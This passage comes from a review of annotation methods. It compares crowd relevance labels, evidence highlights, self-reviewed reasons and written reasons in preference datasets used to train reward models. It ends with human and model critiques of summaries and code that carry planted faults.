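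These corrections seem to come from a vote that combines the first worker with four reviewers, although Kutlu and colleagues attribute them to "the second-stage reviewer". The corrected labels are 96% accurate (78% plus 18%), which matches the accuracy reported for that vote. With one reviewer, accuracy was only 85%.

| What the requester buys | Judgments per page | Accuracy, two grades | Accuracy, three grades |
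|---|---|---|---|
| One label with an excerpt | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| The same, plus one reviewer | 2 | 85% | 75% |
| Five labels with excerpts | 5 | 92% | 84% |
| Five labels with excerpts, after Threshold filtering | 5 | 96% | 91% |
| One label with an excerpt, plus four reviewers | 5 | 96% | 93% |

A second ordinary label would have helped less than the reviewer did, because it adds almost nothing when a coin toss settles disagreements. When the first worker and the reviewer disagreed, the team instead chose "not relevant". With that rule, two independent labels would give about 79% accuracy, assuming that workers are equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant pages.

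Three ordinary labels with excerpts came close to 90%, so each extra judgment added about 5 points, whether it came from a reviewer or another independent worker. Experienced reviewers were only slightly quicker, taking 26 seconds per page compared with 29 for workers who found their own excerpt, though the reviewers also had to write a reason. Reviewers had a clearer advantage with five judgments, where they beat the plain vote by 4 points on two grades and 9 points on three.

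The experiment cannot show how much the excerpt contributed, because no group of reviewers saw the rating without it. Reviewers may have read the whole page and ignored the excerpt. They also agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85), but they had all seen the same suggested answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent workers would be. The team also concedes that reviewers who repeatedly saw ratings from "Tom" might have formed an opinion of his reliability, although many people had written those ratings.

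### Highlights shown to later workers

Experiments by Ramírez and colleagues give some idea of what the evidence contributes without the label. Workers judged whether a research abstract involved older adults, whether it described technology for social interaction, and whether an Amazon review was about a book. Earlier workers had highlighted the passages that supported their answers, and two researchers rated each highlight as good, suboptimal, neutral or bad.

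In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,337 workers to texts with no highlights or to batches in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights. Another group saw all the earlier workers' highlights combined, with a stronger colour for words that more people had marked.

Useful highlights saved time on two of the three tasks. On Amazon reviews, the median decision took 9.5 seconds when every highlight was useful and 15.6 seconds without highlights. Useful highlights saved little or no time on the question about older adults, probably because workers could find an age or the phrase "older adults" quickly without help.

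Highlights did not reliably make workers more accurate. Median accuracy on the question about older adults was 78% when every highlight was useful and 67% without highlights, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On the other two tasks, the medians were the same with and without highlights.

Bad highlights, meaning ones that could lead a worker to the wrong answer, did the most damage when workers also saw some good ones. The table shows F1 scores on abstracts with bad highlights for the question about social technology. Workers who saw no highlights scored 0.72 across all the abstracts.

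| Share of useful highlights in the batch | F1 on abstracts with bad highlights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.18 |
| 66% | 0.55 |

Workers in the 0% group also decided faster than those in the 33% group. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that people who saw only useless highlights soon learned to ignore them, while those who saw a few good ones kept looking at them. The abstracts with bad highlights may also have been harder to begin with, so the highlights probably don't account for the whole drop.

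In a second experiment, the researchers gave workers longer pages with six abstracts each, and 83% of the highlights were useful. Highlights cut the median decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and accuracy stayed at 67%. Workers were also more willing to do the task with highlights, as 41% of those assigned to that version submitted work, compared with 23% of the others. The workers who did the task without highlights may have been more committed, which could have hidden a small gain in accuracy from the highlights.

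A requester who wants to show evidence to later workers therefore has to filter it first. Combining everyone's highlights avoids having to rate each one, and workers who saw the combined highlights did slightly better on all three tasks than workers who saw none, with F1 scores 0.01 to 0.015 higher. The team also tried programs that choose the passages, but the three they used in 2019 produced useful highlights for only 18% to 62% of the texts, and accuracy did not improve.

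### Disputes with the original assessors

The 2018 study, Crowd vs. Expert, also used excerpts to find out who was right when the crowd and TREC disagreed. It examined 200 pages on which the majority vote differed from the NIST assessor's label. Two of the researchers first rated each page without seeing anyone else's rating. They then compared their ratings with those of the assessor and the five workers, read the workers' excerpts, and agreed on the most likely reason for each disagreement.

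The researchers sorted the reasons into five groups: mistakes by the assessor, mistakes by workers, different ideas of what counts as relevant, ambiguous topics, and technical faults such as a page that failed to load.

| Researchers' verdict | NIST's assessors, 200 labels | Crowd workers, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | 51.5% | 51.2% |
| Mistake | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| Different idea of relevance | 20% | 5.6% |
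| Ambiguous topic or technical fault | 7% | About 6% |

The researchers disagreed with the assessor on nearly half of the disputed pages, but they called only 43 of the 200 labels mistakes. One assessor accepted a page as the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, though it was not that website and did not link to it. Other disputes were matters of opinion. For example, an assessor rejected a page with only the first four lines of the theme song from *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, but the researchers thought four lines were enough.

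Based on these verdicts, the crowd appears to be more than 80% accurate. The researchers estimate that they would disagree with the assessor on 47% of all disputed pages. If the assessors were right wherever the crowd agreed with them, the crowd's labels would be about 89% accurate. Counting the crowd as right on a disputed page only when the researchers strongly disagreed with the assessor, as they did on about a quarter of the sample, gives roughly 85%.

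The comparison favoured the crowd, however, because workers had left an excerpt that could persuade a doubtful reader, while the assessors had left only a label. The researchers also had a stake in showing that crowd labels are good, although they made their first ratings blind. They checked only disputed pages, so they could not find mistakes that the crowd and the assessors shared.

The excerpts were more informative about the workers' own mistakes. About 40% of these came from misunderstanding the topic. For example, workers looking for the Wilson's Disease Association quoted a description of the disease. A similar share came from missing something relevant on the page, and 16% were spam. A few workers contradicted themselves, including one who copied a good Sun Tzu quotation, as the topic required, but rated the page "definitely not relevant".

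Excerpts also exposed labels that were right by luck. In 27% of the cases where the researchers agreed with a worker's label, the excerpt suggested that the worker had misunderstood the topic, ignored the instructions or made some other mistake. A comparison with gold labels would have counted these workers as accurate.

Workers who quote the same excerpt can still choose different labels. Four workers quoted the same description of a Norway spruce when judging a page for someone who wanted to know how to identify one. Two rated the page "definitely relevant", one "probably relevant" and one "probably not relevant". The filtering methods would treat all four as reliable. A requester can see from the excerpt that they found the same evidence but disagreed about how much was enough, and could settle this by adding a rule to the instructions. For "not relevant" ratings, the researchers found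 that excerpts usually didn't help explain the disagreement.

### Annotators who review their own reasons

When a question has more than one defensible answer, neither a gold label nor a majority vote can separate mistakes from differences of opinion. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore had four annotators give reasons for their labels on 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. At least a month later, the same four judged every reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it.

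The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it for an item later endorse their own reason. One item pairs a text saying that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason | Its writer, later | The other three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | Rejected it | All rejected it |
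| Neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | Accepted it | All accepted it |
| Neutral | The text does not give the highest price | Accepted it | All accepted it |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected it | Two accepted it, one rejected it |

Entailment and contradiction are both errors by this definition. If the other annotators had decided, contradiction would have counted as a valid label, because two of the three accepted the reason for it even though its writer no longer did.

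When annotators reviewed their own reasons, they endorsed 89% of them. They had given 878 labels across the 500 items, counting each distinct label once per item, and 129 of these (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing the errors raised agreement from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this rise is automatic, since deleting labels that people reject leaves the ones they agree on. But after self-review, the items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each, which means much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes.

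Self-review added almost 60% to the annotation time, with each annotator spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. It can also count a change of mind as an error. Annotators read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, and MicroTalk showed that a bad argument can persuade people to give up a correct answer. Annotators may also reject a clumsily worded reason even though the label is right, because they are asked whether the reason makes sense for the label.

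The researchers tested whether cheaper signals could find the same errors. They ranked the 878 labels by how suspicious each looked and counted the errors in the top 100. A random ranking would find about 15. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label found 35, and ranking by how rarely the other three annotators endorsed its reasons found 47. GPT-4, which read the reasons, found 46. Three trained annotators who judged reasons did better than 100 crowd workers who only chose labels, though the annotators' training may explain this as much as the reasons do.

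Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these data to find what predicts errors under two definitions. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When it meant a reason that the annotator who wrote it later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators apparently stood by their reading of an unclear sentence even when others read it differently. The first result is probably inflated, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves.

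Whether annotators rejected their own reasons depended much more on the annotator than on the item. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own reasons, one who was one standard deviation stricter about 21%, and one who was one standard deviation more lenient about 2%. These estimates are very rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the number of errors found by self-review depends on how self-critical people are as well as how many mistakes they made.

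Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset comes mostly from annotators' stable habits and from certain pairs who understand each other well, rather than from difficult items. Their test only partly supports this. They modelled what determines whether an annotator accepts a reason, and predicted beforehand that if individual viewpoints caused the disagreement, the writer and the writer-judge pair would matter far more than the item.

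| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who judges the reason | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

The item mattered about four times as much as the pairing, and the writer hardly mattered. The judge's strictness was the largest source of variation. A requester who uses second-round judgments to remove labels should therefore have several people judge each reason, because a single strict judge could remove labels that most others would accept.

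## Reasons attached to preferences between model responses

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. To collect reasons, they add a text box where the annotator is asked to explain the choice in a sentence or two.

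Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had annotators compare messages that an AI assistant might send on a user's behalf. In one scenario, an aid worker wants to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One draft contained only this information, while the other added the children's arm measurements and a mother's symptoms of malnutrition. The annotator preferred the first because it "only shares operational data".

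An annotator could have pointed to the medical notes by quoting an excerpt, but couldn't have explained that way why a logistics officer shouldn't see them. A preference also usually depends on something in both responses, or on something that one of them lacks. Free text is therefore the natural choice.

### What annotators wrote, and when

NVIDIA has released two general-purpose datasets of this kind. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) believed *HelpSteer2-Preference* was the first open one with reasons written by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between long AI-written research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*.

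| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Required text | What the team did with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 used for training and validation | 3 to 5 per comparison | A free-form justification | Trained an experimental judge on it |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions | One or two sentences, 10 to 50 words | Analysed it |
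| Lv and colleagues | 5,651 | 16, all with at least a master's degree | One to three sentences on the main reason | Used it only for auditing |
| PrivacyAlign | 1,350 | 599, from more than 20 countries | At least 12 words, plus 6 for each leak or omission | Gave it to a model that scores new responses |

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference first rated each response separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and justified the preference. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder for small differences. The ratings probably influenced the written justifications, since someone who has just marked a response down for correctness already has a reason to give.

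HelpSteer3-Preference used the same scale. Its annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience.

Lv and colleagues had annotators note what the request asked for, read both reports in full, and then compare them side by side on whether they answered the question and on how useful, complete and coherent they were. Annotators then chose a report and wrote down their main reason. The rationale is therefore post hoc, although annotators knew from the start that they would have to write it. Because they were asked for only the main reason, a close decision between two competing considerations may look one-sided.

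In PrivacyAlign, annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something useful, chose a message and explained the choice. After submitting their answers, they saw an AI-written summary of the details in each message and could revise any answer. Tamber and colleagues delayed the summary so that it would not influence the first judgment, and asked the model to list details without judging them. This avoids much of the problem that Palta and colleagues found when people read a model's arguments before rating an answer. But annotators who change their choice can also rewrite their reason, and the summary may influence the new reason.

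Writing a reason probably adds proportionally less time to comparing model responses than to most other labelling tasks. Lv and colleagues encouraged annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. If writing the reason took another minute, it added 7% to 10%, far less than highlighting added for most people who labelled film reviews. The proportion would be higher for short chatbot answers.

### Checking the text

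A reason for a preference is harder to check than an excerpt, because there is no source text to match it against. PrivacyAlign has the most elaborate checks. Its annotation page enforced the minimum lengths and warned annotators who had spent less than 90 seconds on an item. It also showed a dismissible warning if they preferred the only message they had marked as leaking.

A language model then scored every explanation from 1 to 5. A low score meant the explanation was generic or discussed only one message, and a high score meant it compared specific content from both. The model also checked whether the explanation supported the annotator's choice and whether each detail it mentioned appeared in the messages. The team manually reviewed annotators with many flagged explanations and, if it confirmed the problem, deleted all their submissions, including their preferences.

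This makes the reason a test of the annotator, much like the text box in the Wikipedia experiment. The test can improve the dataset even if writing the reason doesn't change anyone's judgment. It would catch "Response A is better and clearer", but probably not a reason written by a chatbot, because chatbots readily write specific comparisons that mention both responses.

Lv and colleagues relied more on the preferences themselves. Applicants had to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. During the main job, 5% of the pairs in each batch came from this set, and annotators whose accuracy fell below 80% had to stop and retrain. The team also resampled any pair that took under three minutes, and the lead annotator audited a random 2% of the comparisons. The team collected written reasons to help with auditing and quality control.

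### How far annotators agreed

| Dataset | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| Lv and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.428 |
| PrivacyAlign | Cohen's kappa | 0.606 |

The two highest figures mostly reflect how the NVIDIA teams cleaned the data. For each comparison, they kept the three most similar votes and discarded the rest. If those three still differed by more than two points on the −3 to 3 scale, they discarded the comparison.

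Suppose four annotators vote −3, 1, 1 and 2, where a negative number favours the first response. The team keeps the three closest votes, 1, 1 and 2, which average to a slight preference for the second response, and drops the vote of the annotator who thought the first was much better. If the votes are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, which is too wide, so the team discards the whole comparison.

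In HelpSteer2-Preference, this second rule removed 10% of the comparisons and raised kappa to 0.843. The team then dropped the 22% of the remaining comparisons whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. The two steps together removed about 30% of the comparisons. Part of the rise in kappa is automatic, as it was in VariErr NLI.

The filter uses only the scores. The annotator who voted −3 may have noticed a false claim that the other three missed, and reading that annotator's reason would be the quickest way to find out. But reviewing every reason, as VariErr NLI did, takes much longer than applying a formula to the scores.

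HelpSteer3-Preference kept comparisons that averaged to zero in its analysis, so its 0.890 is most fairly compared with the 0.843. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because weighted kappa also rises when annotators use more of the scale. Annotators of the general, science and coding comparisons tended to call one response "better", while those of the multilingual comparisons stayed near the middle of the scale.

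Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Scale AI, the contractor for the first three groups, had also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, who stayed near the middle too. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, yet the coding annotators gave strong preferences.

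The 16 report annotators had harder choices than the 599 people in PrivacyAlign, so their lower agreement does not mean that they were worse judges. Lv and colleagues had kept the two best reports for each request, since an obviously bad report teaches a model little. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair of messages only if three language models all found a leak in at least one of them and most of the models agreed on which message was better. The PrivacyAlign annotators had also all seen the AI summary, which may have raised agreement as ChatGPT's explanations did in *Closing the Loop*.

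Even among the reports, agreement varied by subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, though every annotator followed the same reading procedure and wrote a reason for each judgment.

### Nobody chose without giving a reason

All four teams required a reason with every comparison, and none describes a matching group that chose without giving reasons, so the agreement figures cannot show whether the requirement helped. Before its main study, the PrivacyAlign team ran three pilots with five annotators each, and along the way it added minimum lengths, simplified the instructions and reduced the workload. A requester can learn from these changes what the team found necessary, but not what effect each one had.

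Even with these datasets, a requester has to rely on evidence from other tasks. The 15-point gain on web pages may not carry over, because annotators of model responses are often graduates or specialists whom the requester has already tested. Writing reasons could also worsen preferences that rest on an overall impression, as it did in the jam experiment.

HelpSteer3-Preference offers indirect evidence that requiring rationales does not reliably stop annotators from choosing whichever response is longer or better formatted. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones, then tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with one containing a planted error. Each response comes in a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings and bold text.

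| Correct response against wrong one | English model picks the correct one | Multilingual model picks the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Both concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct one concise, wrong one long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Both long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Both long, only the wrong one formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The English and multilingual models were equally good at finding the error when the answers matched in length. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's score fell by 25 points and the multilingual model's by 6. Both sets of annotators had written a reason for every choice, so this requirement did not keep a preference for longer answers out of the English data.

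This doesn't prove that the English annotators were careless. Longer answers may have been better in the pairs they saw, and the reward model may then have applied the pattern where it did not hold. Requiring a reason could even make the problem worse, because "more detailed" is easy to write. Lv and colleagues warned their annotators that length, rich formatting and the number of citations should not decide the choice. Such a warning may do more than an empty text box, but each would have to be tested against a group without it.

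### Whether the stated reason predicts the choice

The ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference work somewhat like reasons, since annotators gave them just before choosing between the responses. The difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. When the preference was strong, the scores differed by three or four points 93% of the time.

The correlation is high partly because the two questions are nearly the same, and the same people answered both in one sitting. It shows that annotators were consistent, but not why they found one response more helpful. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still leaned toward the same response, so something the helpfulness scale did not capture must have influenced the choice, and a written reason could show what it was.

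In PrivacyAlign, annotators mostly objected to leaks. In the training data, they marked 57.6% of messages as leaking and 16.7% as omitting something useful. However, the team had selected pairs with a leak, and annotators never saw the emails, calendars and other records the assistant had drawn on, so they could usually notice an omission only if the other message included the missing detail.

In this dataset, a privacy leak cited as a reason should predict the annotator's choice well, but partly because the page asked annotators to put privacy first and warned them if they preferred the only message that leaked. This would have steered even those who chose by instinct toward making their reason and choice match.

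The automated audit has a similar limit. It can show that an explanation argues for the chosen message, but not that the argument led to the choice. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that an explanation can do the first without the second.

A better test would be to edit the response and collect new preferences. If an annotator says that the medical notes made the second email worse, the researcher can delete the notes and show the pair to other annotators. If they prefer the first email as often as annotators did before the deletion, the notes didn't cause the preference. This applies Zaidan's contrast examples to people's choices instead of a classifier's. The test would work well for a leaked detail or a false claim, but poorly for a reason such as "flows better", which no single deletion can remove.

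### Training on the reasons, or only on the choices

HelpSteer2-Preference allows the most direct comparison, because the team trained several models on the same data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The ordinary kind of reward model reads one response at a time and gives it a score. Training lowers this quantity for each pair:

loss = −m × log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

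Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The loss does not use the sentences the annotators wrote. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference. If the scores are reversed, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference, or three times that for a "much better" pair.

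The alternative was a model that reads both responses, writes a justification and then states which is better. The team trained it to reproduce the annotators' own text. They tested all the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Hard chat questions | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original Llama, asked to judge) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
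| One annotator's justification, then the verdict | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| Up to three annotators' justifications, each with its verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The verdict sentence alone | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A score, trained on preferences | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| A score, trained on ratings and then preferences | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

Training the judge to write the reasons made it about 2 points worse than training it only on which response won, and every kind of scoring model did better than both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. Another possible cause is that the model is trained to reproduce every word of the text, and the verdict is only a few of those words, so most of the training goes into imitating how annotators write.

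Although the overall score does not show it, the judge trained on full justifications did better than the one trained on bare labels on hard chat questions, scoring 82.2 against 80.0. These questions most resemble the comparisons the annotators made. The justification-trained judge's largest loss came from maths and code, where it did slightly worse than the original Llama. Explanations of ordinary chat responses may not prepare a judge well for checking a proof.

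Using several people's reasons for the same pair also raised the score on the hard chat questions from 71.7 to 82.2. That favours collecting more than one reason per comparison, although the extra reasons came with extra verdicts, which may account for some of the gain. The team warns that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 training pairs, and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked. More structured reasons might work better.

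In HelpSteer3-Preference, models that wrote before judging did better than ordinary reward models. The best of them scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, another test of picking the correct response, and averaging 32 attempts at each judgment raised those scores to 85.5% and 78.6%. The best ordinary reward models scored 82.4% and 73.7%.

But these models wrote their own critiques, and the team trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its result instead of having it copy a given text. The gain is evidence that a model can benefit from writing a reason first, but it doesn't show that the model needs to learn from reasons written by people. The two kinds of model also started from different versions of Llama, because the method had failed with the version used for the ordinary reward models. Writing a critique takes more than 100 times as much computing as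 giving a score, so the team considers the critique-writing models impractical for most training.

### Learning criteria from choices alone

Lv and colleagues went further without using any of the annotators' sentences. They trained a model to write a list of weighted criteria for judging reports on a given request. Its training worked as follows:

1. The model reads the request and writes between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a weight.
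2. A second model scores both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion.
3. A program works out each report's weighted average.
4. The first model gets a reward of 1 if the report that people preferred has the higher average, and −1 if it does not.

On held-out comparisons, the criteria picked the preferred report 58.5% of the time before this training and 64.8% afterwards. Adding rewards for well-formed and sensible-looking criteria raised this to 65.7%. The test set has about 565 comparisons, so training on people's choices led to about 35 more correct picks, and the added rewards led to only five more.

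Training with the criteria also improved a system that writes reports. It scored 49.3 on a benchmark of 100 research requests, compared with 43.4 when the criteria came from GPT-5 and 41.8 without this training. The scores are another language model's ratings of the reports.

A model can learn something about what readers value from their choice between two reports, even without their reasons. The reasons can still be useful, because the main ones annotators wrote could show whether the model's criteria include what people complained about. This check would take little effort, since the team already has the data.

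### Reasons given to the judge

Of the four, only Tamber and colleagues report better training results with a method that takes people's reasons as input. They tried two sources of reward for training small assistants not to leak private details.

One was an ordinary approach, in which a model learns from the annotators' preferences and leak labels and then scores new messages by itself. The other was an untrained model that reads the scenario's annotations each time it compares two new messages. It is given the two original messages, each annotator's choice, what the annotator thought was leaked or missing, and the written reason. It is instructed to treat all this as guidance, because annotators make mistakes.

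The table shows the share of test messages that neither leaked sensitive information nor left out anything useful.

| Assistant | Before training | Reward learned from labels | Reward from a judge that reads the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The second method won each time, but the experiment doesn't show that the written reasons were responsible. The judge also had the labels for the scenario it was judging, while the other model had to generalise from other scenarios. In addition, the judge saw which messages annotators had marked as incomplete, but the team had left those labels out of the other model's training because they were rare.

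The omission labels may matter most. The third assistant leaked about equally often with either reward (27.8% with the learned reward and 28.6% with the judge), but it left out useful information in 62.4% of messages with the learned reward and 51.2% with the judge. An assistant trained on leak labels can score well by saying little. To measure what the sentences add, the team would need a third judge that is given all the labels but none of the sentences.

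Annotations also made different language models agree more when they judged new messages. Average kappa between pairs of models rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Models that read the same notes will agree more even if the notes are wrong, so Tamber and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with their own careful labels on 30 scenarios. Kappa on leaks was 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 when the models read annotations of the other message in the pair, and 0.59 when they read annotations of both messages, including the one they were judging.

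The middle figure is the closest to real use, where the message is new and unannotated. A simple majority of the annotators reached 0.62. The gains are plausible, but they depend on 60 messages and on the researchers' own opinions about privacy.

### Accuracy without a gold label

Most preference comparisons have no gold label. Two readers may prefer different research reports because one wants more evidence and the other wants a clear conclusion. Researchers testing whether written reasons improve preference judgments therefore have to use measures other than accuracy, each with its own weakness.

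Agreement between annotators is the most common measure of whether requiring reasons improves preference judgments. It also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare and how many votes the team deletes. If having to explain a choice makes annotators judge responses by length or the number of examples, agreement may rise while the judgments get worse.

Consistency checks repeat a question to the same annotator or compare one answer with another. They catch people who click at random but miss someone who always prefers the longer response, because that person's answers are consistent.

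The labels' later usefulness is measured by training a model on them and testing it, so the result depends on whether the test rewards what the annotators valued. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a reward model trained only on the coding comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where random guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the benchmark scores only whether the code is correct, while they had asked annotators to also consider comments and style. The same model had the highest score of all on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better response also looks better.

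Benchmarks can be biased too. HelpSteer2-Preference's best reward model trailed a rival by 5.7 points on RewardBench's hard chat questions. The two were within about 2 points of each other on the subsets labeled by humans, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points on those labeled by GPT-4. The rival's training data probably included judgments by GPT-4.

Without a gold label, the best a model could achieve is uncertain. Two of the report annotators agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. They therefore consider their model's 65.7% close to the limit and attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

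But the model has to match the majority of three annotators, which can be much more predictable than one individual. The table gives two invented situations that fit the published agreement equally well.

| | All pairs equally contested | Some pairs clear, the rest coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators think | On every pair, about 83% favour the same report | Everyone agrees on 43% of pairs, and opinion on the other 57% is evenly split |
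| Two annotators agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| All three agree | 57% | 57% |
| Best possible match with the majority | 92% | 71.4% |

In the first situation, a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority on 92% of pairs, so a score of 65.7% would leave a lot of room for improvement. In the second, no model could score above 71.4%. The real limit is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%, but it can't be determined from the votes alone.

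The written reasons could help explain why annotators disagree. If the outvoted annotator on a split pair usually misread the request or overlooked a contradiction, a careful model could learn to match the majority. If the outvoted annotators' reasons are as sensible as the others, the choice is a matter of taste and more training won't settle it. Checking this would mean reading a few hundred reasons from split pairs, which is a small job compared with collecting nearly 17,000 judgments.

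A requester could test the requirement by randomly assigning annotators in an ordinary preference job to explain their choices or not. The job would include some pairs in which one response has a planted error, like those in RM-Bench. Because these pairs have a right answer, the test would measure accuracy, though only on factual mistakes, not taste. Making the wrong response longer in half of these pairs would show whether giving reasons makes annotators less likely to favor a response for its length.

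## Written critiques and training on human reasons

A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong with a model's response. Unlike a justification, which accompanies a label, a critique is itself the work requested. Developers use critiques to train models that find faults in other models' answers, and to point out faults that human reviewers would otherwise miss.

### Paying for text instead of labels

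An annotator who compares two responses may write a sentence about the main reason for the choice. Writing a critique takes much longer, because the critic has to find the serious faults in a response and describe each one clearly enough for someone else to fix it. Programmers who looked for bugs in code by hand, the same job that OpenAI's CriticGPT model does, took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

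Paying a fixed price per item is a poor fit for written critiques, because a critic who stops at the first fault earns as much as one who keeps looking. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid their contractors by the hour. At an assumed $30 an hour, a 50-minute critique costs $25, as much as 500 relevance judgments at 5 cents each.

A requester can check a label against a gold label, but nobody has a list of everything a good critique should mention. A reviewer has to judge whether each criticism is true, whether it matters and whether the critic missed something worse. These standards conflict, since a critic who lists 20 possible problems will probably include the worst one along with several that don't exist. Both OpenAI projects solved part of this problem by having people plant a fault in an answer and write down what it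 was, which gave reviewers a known fault to look for.

### Summaries with planted faults

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors, who were fluent in English and mostly native speakers, to critique model-written summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article. The contractors rated several summaries from 1 to 7, ranked them, and listed the faults of each in rough order of importance. Each criticism had to cover a single fault and avoid vague remarks such as "This answer could be better". The contractors also graded the severity of each fault on a four-step scale, with each step meant to be about twice as bad as the last.

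In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

Annotators had to give at least one criticism with any rating below 7, and the team treated a summary without criticisms as flawless. In a variant of the task, annotators also highlighted evidence, marking words in the summary for a false statement and the omitted part of the source for an omission. An excerpt can therefore prove that something is missing when the missing material exists in another document. Workers who judged a web page irrelevant had no comparable passage to quote.

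The team collected about 17,000 critiques of these summaries. Other annotators judged whether each critique was valid and useful, and they found human critiques helpful much more often than those written by the team's best model.

The model could still help people find flaws. In a further experiment, annotators listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or while shown up to eight of the model's criticisms. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw that their writer had written down. Annotators found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote those summaries considered 71% of the criticisms annotators listed with help valid, compared with 73% of those listed without, so the help doesn't seem to have led annotators to accept many more bad criticisms.

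### Code with planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT to produce training data for CriticGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also asked to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

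The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any severe problem
- whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs
- how concise it was
- how good it was compared with the others

The form ended with a box where contractors justified their ratings of critiques. The team wanted these rationales for quality control. A more experienced reviewer rechecked some of the work, typically 14% of a contractor's tasks.

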